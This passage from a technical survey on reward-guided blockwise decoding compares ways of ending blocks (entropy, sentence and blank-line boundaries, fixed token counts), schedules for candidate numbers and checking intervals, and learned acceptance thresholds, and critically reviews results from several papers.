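| High entropy | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
| Full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

Cutting at full stops did better than cutting by entropy on all three measures of quality but took 55% more base-model calls. This supports the idea that complete text is easier to score. It gives no evidence that entropy finds the best places to cut, so the argument for using entropy is that it needs fewer base-model calls.

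Li and colleagues suggest that entropy cuts take less compute because the blocks are shorter, but the averages indicate that this is only part of the reason. Candidates averaged about 22 tokens with full stops and 19 with entropy, a difference of 16%, and the program also scored 34% more candidates with full stops. For a 128-token response, that is roughly seven candidates per block with full stops and between four and five with entropy.

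More rejections could also explain some of the higher reward. A fair comparison would raise the reward goal for entropy cuts until both versions used the same amount of computation. Without that adjustment, the experiment can't show which rule gives better responses for equal computation.

### Several responses at once

Entropy cuts are awkward when a program generates responses to several prompts in one batch, because each response reaches an uncertain point at a different time and may need a different number of attempts. Li and colleagues handle this by ending the blocks of all the responses together, when the average entropy across the batch reaches the threshold.

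Averaging entropy across responses removes much of the reason for using it. Suppose four responses have next-token entropies of 3.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 nats. The first has reached a natural place to cut, but the average is 1.0, below the Mistral threshold of 2.0, so the program keeps generating all four. When the average passes the threshold, some responses may stop in the middle of a predictable phrase.

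The reward on the Mistral model fell from 12.17 when generating one response at a time to 10.78 with two and 9.74 with four. A batch of four lost about a third of the gain over the unsteered model. Base-model calls rose from 568 to 927, and GPT-4's rating fell from 7.66 to 7.48. Li and colleagues propose scheduling each response in the batch separately but have not yet built this into CARDS. Quamar and colleagues returned to fixed-length blocks partly to avoid this problem, because all the responses in a batch then reach the scorer together.

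## Do natural boundaries beat a fixed token count?

On mathematics problems, ending blocks at blank lines has worked better than ending them every 64 or 128 tokens when the model and scorer were the same. The evidence is weaker for other tasks, because experiments that change the kind of boundary usually also change the number of blocks or the search method.

### The case for natural boundaries

A block is easier to score when it ends with a complete thought. If a candidate stops after "so the total cost is 3", the next token could turn the number into 36 or 3.50, or end the sentence. The score has to account for all of these possibilities unless the block continues to the end of the sentence, where the number is settled.

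Complete thoughts also look more like the scorer's training data. Developers usually train process reward models on solutions divided into steps, and outcome reward models on whole responses, which seldom stop mid-sentence. Many systems therefore end segments at step boundaries. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, ended each step at a blank line when they used their process reward model in a beam search.

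Two experiments outside reward-guided decoding support the same conclusion. *Think in Sentences* (2026) tested inserting extra markers into a language model's text, either at the ends of sentences or every 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens. Sentence markers gave the best results, and fixed spacing worked best when it was close to the usual sentence length. The same number of markers at random positions helped much less, so the number of markers doesn't explain the result.

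*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) describes training a reasoning model by rewarding slices of its solutions. Cutting the solutions at line breaks and words such as "Wait", with limits on slice length, gave 61.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 58.7% for fixed-length slices. Letting a language model choose the cuts gave 61.6% but raised training time from 19 hours to 35. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so the 2.6-point gap between the first two methods is less than one question.

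### The case for fixed counts

With a fixed token count, the developer sets one number and doesn't have to define a step, which is hard for a table or a poem. All the candidates in a round are also equally long, which makes the comparison fairer. Reward scores tend to rise with length, so a candidate could otherwise win by having a longer sentence.

Equal-length blocks also help with batching. If blocks end at natural steps, the program has to wait for the longest candidate before it can score any of them. In *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that on AIME problems the longest step was far longer than the average one, and much of the GPU sat idle while the program waited for it.

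Their system, FlashTTS, uses the idle time to continue the finished candidates before the scorer has chosen among them. If the program keeps one of these, part of its next step has already been generated. Together with better scheduling and memory use, this cut waiting time by 38% to 68% on a single consumer GPU. Uneven steps are therefore less of a problem, at least for a single user. On a shared server, the extra work is harder to fit into idle time. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that working ahead like this doubled the active candidates per request, from about three to six, and raised the number of scorer checks to two or three times the usual level.

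Natural boundaries can also miss the points where a response's direction is decided. *DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry solution in which the goal was to maximise "the area of the rectangle, which is A = lw". The word "which" was an important decision point, although no reader would divide the solution there. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to both fixed lengths and marker words, and cuts where the model has little confidence in its next word.

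This is close to the entropy rule in CARDS, which has its own weaknesses. *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that entropy can be high because several synonyms fit, even when the choice hardly affects what follows. Entropy can also be low where the base model makes a mistake, and then the rule won't cut near it.

### Blank lines against 64 and 128 tokens

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of boundary directly in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. They used ordinary blockwise best-of-5 decoding, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, on problems from the MATH benchmark. The last column of the table applies the earlier KL bound, which is 0.81 nats per choice for n = 5.

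| Where blocks end | Accuracy | Scoring steps per solution | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 79.9% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Every 128 tokens | 77.2% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Every 64 tokens | 73.0% | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Without guidance, the model reached 68.5% when generating solutions step by step and 71.1% when generating them in one pass. Over these baselines, cutting every 64 tokens gained 2 to 4.5 points, and cutting at blank lines gained 9 to 11.

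The 64-token blocks end in worse places than blank-line blocks and are also scored more often, so their result mixes two effects. The two fixed rules differ only in scoring frequency, and the more frequent one was 4.2 points less accurate. A fairer comparison with blank lines would use a fixed length that also gives 7.2 scoring steps, or about 85 tokens. Linear interpolation between the two fixed-length results puts accuracy at that length at about 75%, five points below blank lines. This suggests that the kind of boundary itself matters, though the estimate relies on only two results.

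The lead over 128-token blocks is less certain. Accuracy with blank lines had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs, so the 2.7-point lead could be partly due to chance.

The scorer also gave splitting at blank lines an advantage. Shen and colleagues built it on an existing process reward model that reads a special token at the end of each reasoning step, and they trained it to predict the value of each step. Splitting at a fixed token count can put that special token in the middle of an equation. The gap might have been smaller with a scorer trained on prefixes that end anywhere, like the one in value-guided search.

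Another experiment in the same paper kept the blank-line cuts but ignored the scorer at random and picked any candidate. Accuracy was 76.9% when this happened a quarter of the time and 75.0% when it happened half the time. Cutting every 64 tokens was therefore less accurate than cutting at blank lines and ignoring half of the scorer's choices.

### Sentences and paragraphs

For general instructions, Shen and colleagues compared three natural rules and no fixed count. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards helpfulness with a reward model trained on complete responses. Reward models also supplied the ratings in this table:

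| Where blocks end | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Sentences and paragraphs | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Sentences only | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.253 |
| Paragraphs only | 0.646 | 0.378 | 0.240 |

On helpfulness, the combined rule beat sentences alone by 0.009, about the normal variation between runs. Its lead on honesty and truthfulness was larger, at around 0.03. Paragraphs alone kept about three quarters of the gain in helpfulness. The rules probably produced different numbers of blocks, so frequency may again explain part of the differences.

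How a program handles a boundary can matter more than where the boundary falls. Many programs append the chosen block to the earlier text and have the model reprocess everything. On this task, doing so lowered helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.469, even with no selection. Shen and colleagues suggest that reprocessing changes how the model represents the earlier text, for example because the text around a space is tokenized differently. When the program instead carried the model's cache across each boundary, helpfulness stayed at 0.575. In mathematics, where steps ended at blank lines, reprocessing did no clear harm.

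### Fixed blocks in STARS

STARS, the method of Quamar and colleagues, is essentially CARDS with blocks of a fixed token count. It keeps the acceptance formula and rising reward threshold. It needs no entropy threshold, but the developer still has to choose a reward goal and a temperature.

Quamar and colleagues scored the dialogue tasks with a small general-purpose reward model (304 million parameters) and the film reviews with a small sentiment classifier (66 million). They tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two fine-tuned versions of one of them. They gave best-of-n about 10 candidates so that both methods used similar computation. A GPT-4-series model then chose between each steered response and an unsteered one, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

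| Task | STARS, average win rate | Best-of-n, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | 65.4% | 65.0% |

With similar computation, choosing repeatedly at fixed cuts tied with choosing once at the end. In the harmlessness comparisons, the judge was told to decide only which response was less harmful, so those results provide little evidence about helpfulness.

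Quamar and colleagues also prefer fixed blocks because, they say, cutting by uncertainty adds computation. But calculating the entropy adds almost none, so any saving from fixed blocks would have to come from elsewhere, such as easier batching.

### Fixed blocks and entropy cuts side by side

Lin and Zhang ran chunk-level beam search and CARDS with the same base models and reward models. The beam search used fixed blocks of 30 tokens. It kept 6 partial responses and generated 6 continuations of each, so it compared 36 candidates per round. CARDS drew one candidate at a time and ended each segment at an entropy of 1.5 nats for safety and helpfulness, or 2.0 for reasoning.

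| Test | 8B model, fixed blocks | 8B model, entropy cuts | 3B model, fixed blocks | 3B model, entropy cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 34.9% | 35.6% | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Helpfulness, out of 10 | 8.39 | 8.41 | 7.91 | 7.71 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 90.5% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 51.2% | 50.3% | 41.0% | 40.1% |

Neither method is better overall. The largest gap, 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), comes from a test with 100 questions. On a third model, Qwen3-8B, 18% of attacks succeeded under both methods. CARDS was 3.5 to 5 times faster, but much of the speedup probably comes from drawing fewer candidates. The comparison therefore shows that CARDS takes less compute than a wide beam search, but it doesn't show which segment boundaries are better.

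Their own method, gradient-guided reward optimisation, also cuts by entropy:

1. The base model writes until its next-token entropy reaches the threshold, which ends the segment.
2. The program uses the reward model's gradient to find a first token for the segment that should raise the reward. They call this a nudging token.
3. The base model rewrites the segment, starting from that token.
4. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward.

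On the 8-billion-parameter model, this method had the lowest attack success rate (26.2%) and the highest scores on helpfulness (8.75), ARC-Challenge (94.3%) and MMLU-Pro (54.0%). Much of the gain comes from the gradient. Without it, the method is blockwise best-of-n with entropy cuts, and 38.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34.9% for the fixed-block beam search. This version did better than the beam search on both reasoning tests (93.0% on ARC-Challenge), although it compared far fewer candidates at a time. The two still differed in block length. At a threshold of 1.5, the full method inserted a nudging token about once every 10 tokens, so its segments were much shorter than 30 tokens.

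The entropy threshold has to be tuned carefully. On 100 harmful prompts, raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 increased successful attacks from 26% to 38%, while lowering it to 0.5 only reduced them to 25% and required many more interventions. The right value also depends on the model. Lin and Zhang used 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, while the original CARDS experiments used 3.0 for an older Llama model. A fixed token count transfers more easily between models.

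### Matching the rule to the scorer, task and length

The scorer's training data is the best guide to where to cut. A process reward model trained on steps should get blocks that end with the delimiter used in its training. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) divides training solutions at high-entropy tokens, excluding symbols such as opening brackets, and Liu and colleagues train their scorer on low-confidence cuts. Cuts of the same kind suit these scorers better than blank lines do. A value function trained on prefixes of every length can score blocks of a fixed token count. For an outcome reward model, sentence ends are the safer choice. In the CARDS experiments, they gave higher rewards than entropy cuts but required more computation.

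Whether natural boundaries are available depends on the task. Mathematical solutions often have a blank line between steps, and most prose has full stops. A fixed token count is more practical when the layout is irregular, or when many users share a server and uneven blocks would waste server time.

Natural boundaries matter most when blocks are short. A fixed cut might leave 10 tokens of an unfinished sentence at the end of a block, which is more than half of a 16-token block but only about 0.2% of a 4,096-token one. In long reasoning, cutting at every step would require the scorer to choose among candidates hundreds of times, so it makes sense to merge steps. With its strongest model, VG-Search got the best results by checking every three steps.

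*RREDCoT* proposes a hybrid method for finished reasoning that splits the text at line breaks, then merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. A decoder can't do this because it hasn't yet generated the rest of the response. It could instead generate a minimum number of tokens and then stop at the next end of a sentence or step, with an upper limit in case none comes. This would keep most of the control over segment length that a token count gives and avoid most mid-sentence cuts.

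## Should block length and effort change during a response?

Most blockwise methods use the same settings from the first block to the last. A method could instead vary the number of candidates, the block length, or the score a candidate needs to be accepted. CARDS varies the last two, ending blocks at uncertain tokens and raising its reward threshold as the response grows. Later methods each focus on one setting, and some change it only between problems, not within a response.

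### More candidates for early blocks

AdaSearch, the method in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, keeps the block length fixed and draws more candidates for early blocks than for late ones. Its main schedule reduces the number of candidates by a constant factor γ:

$$n_i = n_1\,\gamma^{\,i-1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where n_i is the number of candidates for block i. For dialogue, Quamar and colleagues used four blocks of 32 tokens and 120 candidates in total, or 3,840 sampled tokens. Best-of-30 on complete responses samples the same amount of text. The last column applies the earlier KL bound to each schedule.

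| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9.7 |
| Halving (γ = 0.5) | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Linear decay | 42 | 34 | 26 | 18 | 9.6 |
| Quadratic decay | 60 | 36 | 16 | 8 | 8.8 |

An even split gives the highest bound, so the uneven schedules may stay slightly closer to the base model. Quamar and colleagues also ran the three decaying schedules in reverse, giving the last block the most candidates.

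They tested eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. GPT-4.1 compared each steered response with an unsteered one and had to pick a winner, so 50% means no improvement. These are average win rates over the eight models:

| Task | Best-of-30 | Rising (average of three) | Uniform | Decaying (average of three) | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
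| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% | 67.9% |

The order is the same on every task, except that best-of-30 beats the rising schedules on film reviews. Most of the improvement over best-of-30 comes from choosing block by block. Uniform blocks add 4 to 8 points, and the decaying schedules add another 1 to 2 on average. The halving schedule does better, beating uniform blocks by 2 to 5 points. The largest gain over best-of-30 that Quamar and colleagues highlight is on mathematics with Mistral 7B, where the win rate rose from 53.7% to 74.3% with uniform blocks and 77.2% with decaying schedules.

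Some models were exceptions. A rising schedule did best on dialogue for a Llama model trained with DPO, and on mathematics for DeepSeek 7B and Pythia 6.9B. With 300 prompts, a single win rate of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so some of these exceptions may be due to chance.

The mathematics results are win rates, not accuracy. The judge, GPT-4.1, was told to prefer longer and more detailed solutions when both answers were right. Pythia won only about 20% of its comparisons under every schedule, so steering made its solutions worse in the judge's view. Quamar and colleagues attribute such low win rates to the model's limited reasoning ability. Limited ability would explain low accuracy, but not why the model loses to its own unsteered responses.

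In a separate test on 50 prompts, values of γ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. With 120 candidates and γ = 0.1, the first block would get about 108 and the last two blocks would have no alternatives. At γ = 0.9, the schedule is close to uniform.

AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search by changing the number of partial responses it keeps. If k_i is the width at block i, the program draws k_i continuations of each of the k_{i−1} existing beams and keeps the best k_i. The number of blocks it generates is

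$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} k_{i-1}k_i, \qquad k_0 = 1$$

Widths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, require 50 blocks, about the same as the 52 for a constant width of 4. On HH-RLHF, the average win rate over four models was 82.2% with decreasing widths, 78.7% with constant widths and 75.0% with increasing widths. Spending more effort early therefore helped more here than with a single path.

### Do early tokens matter most?

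Quamar and colleagues argue that the opening sets the direction of a response. They illustrate this with a pep talk for a teenager who wants to quit school. Six possible openings score between 0.05 and 0.92, and the best begins "I'm proud you spoke up". A program that draws only three of the six has a 50% chance of missing the best one.

They also measured how much candidates' scores vary at each position, on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. The variance fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Extra candidates help more where scores vary more, but this drop is too small to explain the results. In the Gaussian model used earlier, with an exact scorer, the gain from a block is the standard deviation of its candidates times g_n. Going from 30 candidates to 64 raises g_n from 2.04 to 2.34, while going from 30 to 8 lowers it to 1.42. If the variance is about 63% lower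 at the third block, the halving schedule gains 3% less in total than uniform blocks, and linear decay gains only 0.5% more. The halving schedule's lead therefore probably comes from something missing from the model, such as a good opening improving all later candidates.

This is likely for harmful requests because a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this tendency to explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. But *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a safety training method for reasoning models that keeps the KL divergence from the base model high throughout responses to safety prompts. With a model trained this way, more of the important choices may come after the opening.

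Openings also matter in long mathematical reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided solutions at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer from the first part alone. When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was right about 40 percentage points less often. The gap was 43 points for hard questions and 33 points for easy ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

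In one experiment, a program generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, kept the 16 that a process reward model scored highest, and took a majority vote over their finished solutions. Across four models, this used less than 30% of the tokens needed to finish all 64, and average accuracy was between 0.1 points lower and 1.1 points higher. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to score. Using most of the candidates on a first block of 32 tokens would therefore be a poor choice for this kind of task.

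Stronger models may also depend less on how a response begins. Liao and colleagues gave eight models flawed first steps for 53 competition questions. Seven lost 3.7 to 11.4 points of accuracy, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none. Avoiding a bad start helps less if the model can recover from one.

Concentrating effort on early blocks should work worst when the reward depends on the end of the response. Quamar and colleagues mention two such cases, the plot twist of a story and the return statement of a program, but tested neither. More candidates also increase the risk of over-optimisation, and their scorer predicted the final reward least accurately at the first block.

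A schedule based on position also can't respond to what the model has written. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) makes this point about schedules that change the sampling temperature from block to block. An alternative is to let the base model's uncertainty set the number of candidates, as Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) do in *Entropy-informed Decoding*. At each token, their beam search considers

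$$\max\left(1,\; \left\lfloor B_{\max}\,\frac{H}{\log |\mathcal{V}|} \right\rfloor\right)$$

continuations, where H is the next-token entropy, |𝒱| is the vocabulary size and B_max is the largest number allowed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and B_max = 10, an entropy of 3 nats gives two continuations and an entropy of 0.2 gives one.

Evans and colleagues proved that such a rule makes smaller total errors than using a fixed number of continuations whenever entropy varies. The proof assumes that similar next-token probabilities lead to similar future scores, and it applies to searching for probable text, not high-reward text. For a blockwise decoder, the spread of scores among the first few candidates might therefore be a better signal.

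### Choosing how often to check

Adaptive VG-Search changes the interval between checks. As described earlier, VG-Search keeps several partial solutions and runs the scorer every g steps. Chen and colleagues chose g separately for each difficulty level and each number of generations, using one of two rules:

- To save computation, start at g = 1 and increase g for as long as accuracy stays at least as high as at g = 1.
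- To maximise accuracy, try every g from 1 to 4 and take the most accurate.

The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the scorer had 1.5 billion parameters. The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with the second rule. Chen and colleagues chose g on 250 separate problems in one version and on the test problems themselves in the other. DVTS is a form of beam search that divides the budget among independent searches.

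| Generations | Beam search | Best-of-n | DVTS | Adaptive, separate problems | Adaptive, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 89.3% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| 256 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The reported 3.1-point gain over beam search comes from the first row and holds for both versions. At the larger budgets, the version tuned on separate problems leads beam search by only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The reported 3.6-point gain over best-of-n comes from the last row and depends on tuning with the test problems. The version tuned on separate problems gains 3.2 points there. The lead over DVTS is less than one point at every budget, or at most five problems out of 500.

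The savings in computation are clearer. The version tuned on separate problems needed 51% to 59% as much computation as beam search. Most of this saving comes from generating less text, because VG-Search writes the steps between checks only once.

The benefit of adapting g to difficulty is less certain. The comparison includes no fixed interval of two or three steps. In the fixed-interval experiments, g = 3 had already raised the same model's best accuracy by about 4 points, so much of the gain may come from checking less often on all problems. The tuning data also include only 50 problems per difficulty level, so one problem changes accuracy by 2 points, which can be enough to change the chosen g.

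The interval also stays the same throughout a solution. Chen and colleagues call this a limitation because one solution can contain both routine algebra and a difficult decision.

### A formula for the best granularity

A formula for the best interval would make this tuning unnecessary. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) propose one in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (GRACE). Their granularity g runs from 0, where the scorer rates only complete solutions, to 1, where it rates every step. A larger g therefore means more frequent checks, the opposite of its meaning in VG-Search.

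With a compute budget C, the program can afford

$$N(g) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{gen}} + c_0 + c_1 g}$$

solutions, where C_gen is the cost of generating one and c₀ + c₁g is the cost of checking it. The model assumes that the scorer's accuracy increases with g, from α₀ for complete solutions to α₁ for single steps. Finer checks thus make each choice more reliable but leave fewer solutions to choose from. It also assumes that the probability of success is log-concave in g, which rules out several separate peaks.

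The main theorem gives a budget C* above which fine checks are better and below which coarse checks are better:

$$C^{*} = \frac{1-(1-\delta)^{N_0}}{\delta}\cdot\frac{c_1}{(c_0+C_{\text{gen}})^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_0}{\alpha_1+\alpha_0-1}$$

Here δ is the probability that one sampled solution is correct, and N₀ is a solution count that the paper doesn't define. Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that fine checks suit large budgets and hard problems, and coarse checks small budgets and easy problems.

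The formula doesn't support this conclusion. C* falls as δ rises, so the formula favours fine checks on easier problems. If α₀ is 0.7, raising α₁ from 0.71 to 0.9 also makes the threshold about 14 times higher, although more accurate step checks should lower it. The units don't match either, because C is an amount of computation and the formula gives the inverse of one.

The problems begin with the formula for the probability of success:

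$$F = 1 - (1-\delta)^{N}(1 - P_{\text{sel}})$$

P_sel is the probability that the scorer picks a correct solution. If P_sel is 0, the program should always fail, but with δ = 0.5 and N = 4 the formula still gives a 94% chance of success.

The experiments can still be informative without the theorem. Krasniqi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, comparing best-of-n using an outcome reward model with beam search using a process reward model.

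| Problems | Candidates | Scoring complete solutions | Scoring every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Scoring complete solutions worked better on easy problems, and scoring every step worked better on hard ones. The budget never changed which method won, although the paper's text says that step scoring won on both kinds of problem at the larger budget. The results are therefore consistent with checking more often on harder problems. However, the methods also used different scorers and searches, so granularity may not have caused the differences. In the VG-Search experiments, larger budgets favoured less frequent checks, the opposite of what GRACE predicts.

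The adaptive method, GRACE-Adapt, estimates each problem's difficulty with a small model and sets g accordingly. It reached 78.5% on MATH-500, compared with 76.1% for beam search. On the 2024 AIME its lead was 3.4 points, which is one problem out of 30. The published algorithm generates complete solutions and then scores them, so it never selects a block partway through. The results are therefore weak evidence about how long a block should be.

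### Learned acceptance levels

A program that draws candidates one at a time needs a rule for when to stop. CARDS uses a threshold that depends only on the prompt, the length so far and the developer's reward goal. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a learned acceptance level that depends on the text so far.

Their target is the base model's distribution reweighted by e^{r/β}. Let v̂ be the estimated soft value divided by β, and let A be the acceptance level. The program accepts a candidate z with probability

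$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\hat{v}(x,\,y^t,\,z) - A(x,\,y^t)}\right)$$

Exact rejection sampling sets A to the highest value v̂ could take, which is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. If the candidates at some point all have values of around 5, the program accepts each with probability e^{−5}, or 0.7%, and needs about 150 draws. If A is instead a learned level of 6, the probability is 37% and the program needs about three draws. Lowering A does not change the candidates' relative chances as long as none exceeds it. As in CARDS, candidates far above A appear less often than they should.

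The level consists of a learned prediction b of the next value and a safety margin τ:

$$A(x, y^t) = b(x, y^t) + \tau, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(\hat{v} - b)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, the developer chooses the error rate δ, and training determines λ. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, then guarantees that a candidate exceeds the level with probability at most δ, averaged over the texts the program reaches. A smaller δ gives more accurate sampling but more rejections.

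The theory covers ordinary language models, but Madhow and colleagues ran their text experiments only on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked positions. One task asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. Each correct letter earned a third of the reward. Responses were 32 tokens long, and the figures for both acceptance methods use β = 0.1.

| Method | Average reward | All three letters correct | Base-model computation |
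|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.77 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.89 | 75% | 2.0 |
| Fixed acceptance level | 0.92 | 83% | 12.6 |
| Learned acceptance level | 0.92 | 82% | 1.6 |

In the experiments, the learned level gave almost the same rewards as the fixed level with an eighth of the computation. This doesn't follow from the theory, because with the δ of 0.5 used here and 32 generation steps, the paper's upper bound on the sampling error is greater than 1, the largest error possible.

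In another test, the method completed polite refusals to prompts not seen in training. It raised the reward by 0.50 standard deviations with 1.75 times the computation of an unsteered response, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 with twice the computation. The advantage was therefore much smaller on varied prompts. Neither test shows how the method would work with long blocks from a conventional language model.

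### What the program needs to know in advance

AdaSearch needs a rough estimate of the response's length in advance. Decaying schedules use more candidates than a uniform schedule when a response ends early. If a response planned for four blocks ends after two, the halving schedule has used 96 of its 120 candidates and the uniform schedule only 60. In longer responses, halving leaves too few candidates for the later blocks. For 16 blocks with an average of 30 candidates, γ = 0.5 would assign 240 candidates to the first block, about two to the eighth, and at most one to each block after that, which leaves no choice between candidates. A γ of about 0.87 would preserve the eightfold drop from first block to last, but Quamar and colleagues tuned γ only for short responses. A large first block also needs more memory and delays the first words shown to the user.

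Adaptive VG-Search needs a difficulty level for each problem. The MATH benchmark supplies one, but a user's question doesn't come with one. If the program mistakes a hard problem for an easy one, it checks too rarely and may lose accuracy. The reverse mistake mostly wastes computation, so g = 1 is the safer choice when difficulty is unknown and the budget is small.

Krasniqi and colleagues tested the effect of poor difficulty estimates. When GRACE-Adapt treated every problem as having a 50% chance of success, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.5% to 76.8%, only 0.7 points above beam search. They report that GRACE-Adapt beat every fixed method when the estimates were off by 30%, but they give no accuracy figures for that test.

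Learned acceptance levels require a trained value function and sample texts from the steered program, but no difficulty label. Madhow and colleagues train the levels in order, because each one must suit the texts that the earlier levels let through. The simplest version uses the current value as the prediction b and learns only λ and the margin τ. If the level is too low for a new kind of prompt, the program accepts nearly everything and hardly steers. If it is too high, the program may reject hundreds of candidates before it accepts one, so a practical system needs a limit on the number of attempts.
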